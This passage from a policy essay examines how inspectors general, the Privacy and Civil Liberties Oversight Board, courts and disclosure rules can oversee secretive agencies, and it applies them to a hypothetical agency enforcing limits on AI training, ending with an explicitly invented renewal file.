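GAO is better protected from the President because it belongs to Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head when Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. But GAO has weaker access, because under a 2011 directive intelligence agencies are to cooperate with its auditors in general but keep them away from core intelligence activities. An AI inspection agency that relied on intercepted messages might claim the same exception for its threat assessment.

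Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine, so they can often get files quickly, but they are easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed a group of nominees to oversight posts. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* that several will lead agencies that the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened.

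#### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and the President fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The third Democrat also lost her seat, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member.

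LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favor and ordered their reinstatement. His *Memorandum Opinion* describes the Board as independent and nonpartisan. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025) suspended the ruling during the appeal. The appeals court then put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar one (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

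The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. It held that Congress may not stop the President from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the reasoning probably applies to most commissions that use executive power, which includes issuing rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them. The Board only reads files and writes reports, so its members can argue that the decision does not apply to them. They must also show that Congress meant to protect them at all, the question the D.C. Circuit identified in its 2025 order.

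The case was still before that court in November, when James (2026) argued for the Board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. That month, a panel of the court weighed removals from two obscure government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). After *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the head of an agency enforcing an AI ban at any time. A separate body that only reviews and reports has a better chance of staying independent, though no court has settled this.

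The Board continues to publish without a quorum. In October 2024 it adopted a policy under which staff reports can come out "as long as one member remains", as Williams told a conference in February 2025. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), dated April 2, lists her as the only member. Staff concluded that the program was still valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that FBI agents might now be searching for Americans' messages too rarely and could miss threats as a result.

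Supporters of renewal welcomed the findings, which the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) called a strong case for keeping the program. Civil liberties groups dismissed them, and one critic quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called the document a "BethCLOB report".

The staff may well be right about the program, since they had access to the evidence and most of their critics did not. But readers lost the chance to see a dissent. Sharon Bradford Franklin, a former chair, told The Record that members of the Board had usually attached statements of disagreement to its reports. Three of the five members wrote one for the Board's 2023 report on the same program, so readers without a clearance could at least see where people who knew the secrets disagreed.

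### The state secrets privilege

Courts have a further limit. In a civil lawsuit, the US government may refuse to produce evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, even if the other side cannot prove its case without it. This is the state secrets privilege, which rests on court decisions, chiefly *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It works in three steps:

1. The head of the department that controls the information makes a formal claim, after considering the matter personally.
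2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose something that should stay secret. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look, but the judge need not always read it.
3. If the claim succeeds, the evidence is out of the case. The lawsuit continues without it, or ends if it can't be tried fairly that way.

*Reynolds* also illustrates the risk. Three civilians died in 1948 when a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia. Their widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the families obtained a declassified copy about 50 years later, it described maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment. They accused the government of fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005 because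 officials in the 1950s could reasonably have thought details of the aircraft were sensitive.

The Supreme Court has since applied the privilege generously. In 2022 it let the government refuse to confirm the location of a secret CIA prison in Poland that journalists and a European court had already identified. The next day, it ruled that the main surveillance statute does not replace the privilege.

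Suppose a company sued an AI inspection agency for closing its data center because of a false tip. The agency could claim that disclosing the tip would expose an informant, and the company might lose without learning what the tip was. Criminal defendants have more protection. Under a 1980 law, if a judge finds that a defendant needs secret evidence and that no summary is an adequate substitute, the government generally has to disclose it or give up some or all of the charges. An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny might therefore close facilities and revoke licenses instead of prosecuting.

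### What cleared reviewers can and cannot do

The case for cleared review is strong when the evidence is in an agency's secret files. In its work on telephone records, the Board examined 54 claimed successes and found none that had directly disrupted a plot, which it could not have done from public sources. Reviewers who come back year after year also learn which questions an agency dislikes. Because they read the files in secure rooms, a hostile government learns little from their work. Many weaknesses that an AI inspection agency would want to hide, such as a flaw in a chip sensor, are ones that a few trusted engineers should examine privately.

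The first limit is that reviewers depend on the agency. They usually learn of a file because the agency tells them about it, and the agency helps decide where and on what terms they read it. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's detention program, they worked in a CIA building on computers the agency supplied, and the CIA's inspector general found in 2014 that agency employees had improperly searched those computers. The Senate committee finished a report of more than 6,000 pages, but the public has only a summary of about 500. Reviewers can also be on friendlier terms with the agency they depend on. The chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, for example, approved the letter that left out the new accident estimates.

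Cleared reviewers also struggle to rally support. Wyden had read the court's opinion and wanted senators to know about it before they voted. In his open letter, he mentioned "serious abuses" of Section 702 but could not describe them, so he wrote a second, classified letter and asked colleagues to read it at the Senate's security office. In the House, Thomas Massie read two Top Secret documents in April and announced that the Constitution required him to vote against renewal, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Voters could not judge whether he was right, only whether to trust him, and another member who had read the same documents could have told them the opposite.

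Originator control, which lets the supplier of a report decide who may read it, adds a third difficulty. If the supplier refuses consent, the reviewer sees only the agency's conclusion and has to trust that the report supports it. Requiring suppliers to consent would not work, since an ally might stop sharing reports. Congress could instead forbid an agency from relying on any report that the reviewers were not allowed to read when it makes its case for renewal. The supplier could then still keep the report secret.

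These limits suggest that access matters less than what happens afterwards. Six rules could change what people without clearances receive.

#### A separate classifier

The official who decides whether an inspection record is secret usually works for the agency that the record might embarrass. Congress could have inspectors mark their records provisionally and give a small independent office the final ruling on anything relevant to renewal.

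The Assassination Records Review Board came close to this in the 1990s. Congress gave its five members the power to order the release of files on President Kennedy's murder, and an agency that objected could appeal only to the President. The interagency panel that hears declassification appeals has similar power over single documents, though it is less independent. The Moynihan Commission wanted a supervising office "independent of the agencies that classify". The Knight First Amendment Institute would go further and let the National Archives declassify other agencies' records once they are 25 years old.

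An agency could wear down a separate classifier with volume or with predictions of harm that only its own experts can assess. It could also withhold records without classifying them. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported that in July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for authority to withhold "controlled unclassified information". An AI inspection agency with a similar power could keep a failed audit from the public without classifying it, so the publication rule would have to cover every ground for withholding.

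#### Expiry dates

Keeping information secret longer than necessary shields an agency from scrutiny of its past. The ten-year limit in the Moynihan Commission's proposed statute is too long for an agency that comes up for renewal every five years. If inspection results became public after three years, legislators at the first renewal could read those from the first two years. Shortening the delay to one year would let them read those from the first four.

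The deadline for publication also has to come before the vote. Federal law gives the government 180 days to release significant opinions of the surveillance court. Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026 and, after short extensions, expired on June 12. The deadline for releasing the March opinion was September 13, so officials could have obeyed the law and still withheld the opinion until three months after the votes. A better rule would make all required disclosures due 60 days before the legislature votes.

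Agencies can evade a publication deadline by renewing the secrecy of documents in bulk, releasing them just after they would have mattered, or ignoring the deadline. The Cato Institute (2026), which was suing the FBI for records of Section 702 violations, complained that the bureau finished reviewing some of the records on March 23 but held them for over two more weeks as the vote approached.

The court's opinions provide a small test of the 180-day rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released the 2025 opinion after 178 days. In it, the court thought the FBI's compliance was improving and found that the program met all legal requirements, as ODNI noted at the time. The 2026 opinion, which a senator said "found major compliance problems", was still secret in late November. Two opinions under different officials are weak evidence, but the disclosure model predicts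 this order of release.

By then a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had gone to court. It had requested the opinion on October 7, won fast-track treatment eight days later, written twice more without an answer, and sued on November 24 (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). One benefit of the missed deadline was that it made the opinion a shallow secret, because everyone following the debate knew that the document existed and was late.

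#### A required public record

Congress could require an enforcing agency to publish specific facts every year, such as its costs, the number and findings of its inspections, and which officials disagreed with its threat assessment. This would address selective disclosure, since the agency would no longer choose which numbers to release. American intelligence agencies already publish their total budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes a yearly report on the use of surveillance powers.

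The totals in the Section 702 reports inform the debate but don't settle it. FBI searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Critics can read the fall as proof that most of the earlier searches were unnecessary, but the Board's staff thought it might mean that agents had become too hesitant. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* reported that the two sides still disagreed about what the numbers showed, even after 56 changes to the law in 2024. A total can also hide a change in one type of search. According to Wyden, the category of searches that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025.

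The easiest way for an agency to evade a reporting rule is to define narrowly what it has to count. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The New York Times, reported that the court had barred agencies from using filters that pick out the messages of particular people in contact with foreigners. If officials did not count that filtering as searching, the published totals of searches would have been too low. The statute should define what counts as a search, and auditors should check the totals against the raw logs.

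Dissents need their own rule, because the public paper on Iraq's weapons replaced the names of the dissenting agencies with "some specialists". An agency could technically comply by appointing people who never dissent.

#### A cleared opponent

In most secret reviews, everyone involved either works for the agency or hopes to stay on good terms with it. Congress could appoint a lawyer with a clearance, a staff and full access to the files to argue that the agency should close. Legislators would then hear the best case for closure from someone who had read the evidence, even when the agency's real critics could not see it.

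Courts have tried versions of this. Since 2015 the American surveillance court has had a panel of cleared outsiders it can ask to argue in cases that raise new legal questions. In Britain, "special advocates" have represented people in secret immigration hearings since the late 1990s. After reading the secret evidence, they generally may not discuss the case with the person they represent without permission, so they can't ask whether there is an innocent explanation. An opponent of an AI inspection agency would have the same trouble, because the academic who knows why a threat estimate is wrong may not be cleared to see it.

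Opponents can also make a bad estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its view of Soviet forces. Most of the panel's members already thought the CIA was too complacent, and much of the threat they described later proved exaggerated. The choice of opponent largely determines the argument. An agency with any say in that choice could pick someone weak or someone who thinks the agency should be larger, so legislators who voted against the last renewal should choose instead.

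#### A right to publish

Cleared reviewers could have the right to publish their findings in their own words unless the agency convinced a judge, within a month or so, that a particular passage would cause serious harm. At present an agency can usually insist on the cuts it wants, and it loses nothing by delaying.

No American reviewer of secret programs has such a right in full. The Board came closest with its report on telephone records, keeping its conclusions from the agencies until they were final and then publishing them. With that right, Wyden could have written at least a page on the kinds of violation the court found, without naming a target or a technique. The right alone would not have made the page persuasive, but other senators could have confirmed or disputed it in public.

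The obvious way for an agency to evade these rules is to classify the facts behind a finding, so that the reviewer can publish only an unsupported opinion. An agency's allies might also get rid of the reviewers, and the Board's experience suggests that a quorum rule is a poor defense. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the ways Congress could limit a president's influence over a commission, but the Board's own policy let reports continue with one member. A stricter law could bar publication without at least one member from each party, but a president could then stop the Board from publishing anything by emptying seats. Congress might do better to have reviewers stay in office until their successors arrive.

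#### A burden of proof

The last rule covers what legislators should conclude when evidence is missing. The agency would have to show that it is still needed, and legislators would count any secrecy it could not justify against it. Similarly, judges in ordinary lawsuits may let a jury assume that a party destroyed a document because it was damaging. Some American states have had "sunset" laws since the 1970s, under which agencies close unless the legislature renews them. No legislature seems to have combined the two approaches for secret evidence.

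The difficult word is "justify". A separate classifier could sort the agencies in the disclosure model that truly cannot publish from those that only claim they can't. When one agency in four truly cannot and legislators want a need of at least 0.3, the unneeded agencies, 30 percent of the total, all survive by staying silent. Now suppose that the classifier confirms every true claim and, by mistake, one false claim in five, and that legislators close any silent agency whose claim it rejects. The unneeded agencies that survive are then

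0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.075 + 0.045 = 0.12

or 12 percent of all agencies instead of 30. Most of these really have nothing they can publish, and only a cleared reviewer's word on how much they are needed could help legislators identify them. The rule would also hurt some agencies unfairly. If the classifier wrongly rejected one true claim in ten, nearly 2 percent of all agencies would be needed but closed.

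A rule that ends an agency's powers by default may not stop its work right away. When Section 702 lapsed in June, the surveillance continued. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the court's March approval lasts a year, and the statute lets collection continue until that approval expires, with fines of $250,000 a day for companies that refuse to cooperate. The lapse resulted from a dispute over an appointment, not a judgment about the secret evidence. Talks on a three-year extension had been making progress until the President named Bill Pulte, a political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the law while he held the post. An AI ban with an expiry date would need to specify what happens to inspections, licenses and penalties already under way. If they all continued for a year, the legislature's deadline would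 put little pressure on anyone.

### A renewal file for an AI inspection agency

This example and its numbers are invented. An agency enforces a limit on AI training at 1,200 declared data centers. It costs $300 million a year and closes after five years unless the legislature renews it. It has to publish a file sixty days before the renewal vote.

| Subject | Published | Summarized | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
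| Money | Budget, staff, and companies' costs of compliance | Spending on informants, as one total | Payments to individual informants |
| Inspections | The rule for choosing sites, visits per year, and violations found | Results by type of site, after a year | Sites drawn for future visits |
| Detection | Share of staged violations that inspectors caught, after six months | Number of known blind spots, with the date each was fixed | How to exploit a blind spot |
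| Danger | Dated forecasts with probabilities, and scores for earlier ones | The kinds of evidence behind each forecast | Raw intelligence, and methods for exceeding the limit |
| Disagreement | Dissents, with the office that made them, and the cleared opponent's case for closure | Arguments that rest on secrets | Names of individual analysts |
| Secrecy | Number of records withheld, and the classifier's rulings on them | The reason for withholding each group of records | The records themselves |

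According to the file, inspectors visited 240 randomly chosen sites last year, or one in five, and found no violations. Auditors staged 100 violations, and inspectors caught 45. Someone who broke the limit at a declared site therefore had a 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 chance of getting caught. If violators stand to lose nine times what they could gain, deterrence requires a chance of 0.1, so the agency falls slightly short. Visiting 267 sites would raise the chance to 0.1 without a new detector. The six-month delay gives the agency time to add these visits before potential violators can read the figures.

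The clean record is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, because inspectors miss more than half of the violations they look for. With 240 visits and a detection rate of 0.45, a reader can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 percent of the declared sites, or 33 of them, were breaking the limit. The calculation does not cover undeclared sites. The auditors design the test violations because the agency might otherwise have evaded the test by asking for easy ones.

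None of this settles whether the limit is still worth enforcing. Suppose the agency forecasts that without the limit, developers would carry out six forbidden training runs over the next five years, while its own technical office dissents and expects one. The agency's figure rests partly on intercepted messages that nobody can publish. The cleared opponent has read them and reports that they concern a single company, which has since sold its chips. Publishing that statement exposes no source if the agency has already told the company it was under suspicion. Otherwise the classifier might cut it, and the public would learn only that the opponent thinks the dissent is better supported.

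The agency has withheld 3,100 records that bear on renewal. The classifier has upheld the withholding of 2,700, ordered the release of 300, and not yet ruled on the other 100 because the agency sent them late. Under the burden of proof, the agency may not cite those 100 records in its favor, and legislators may assume the records would not have helped the agency.
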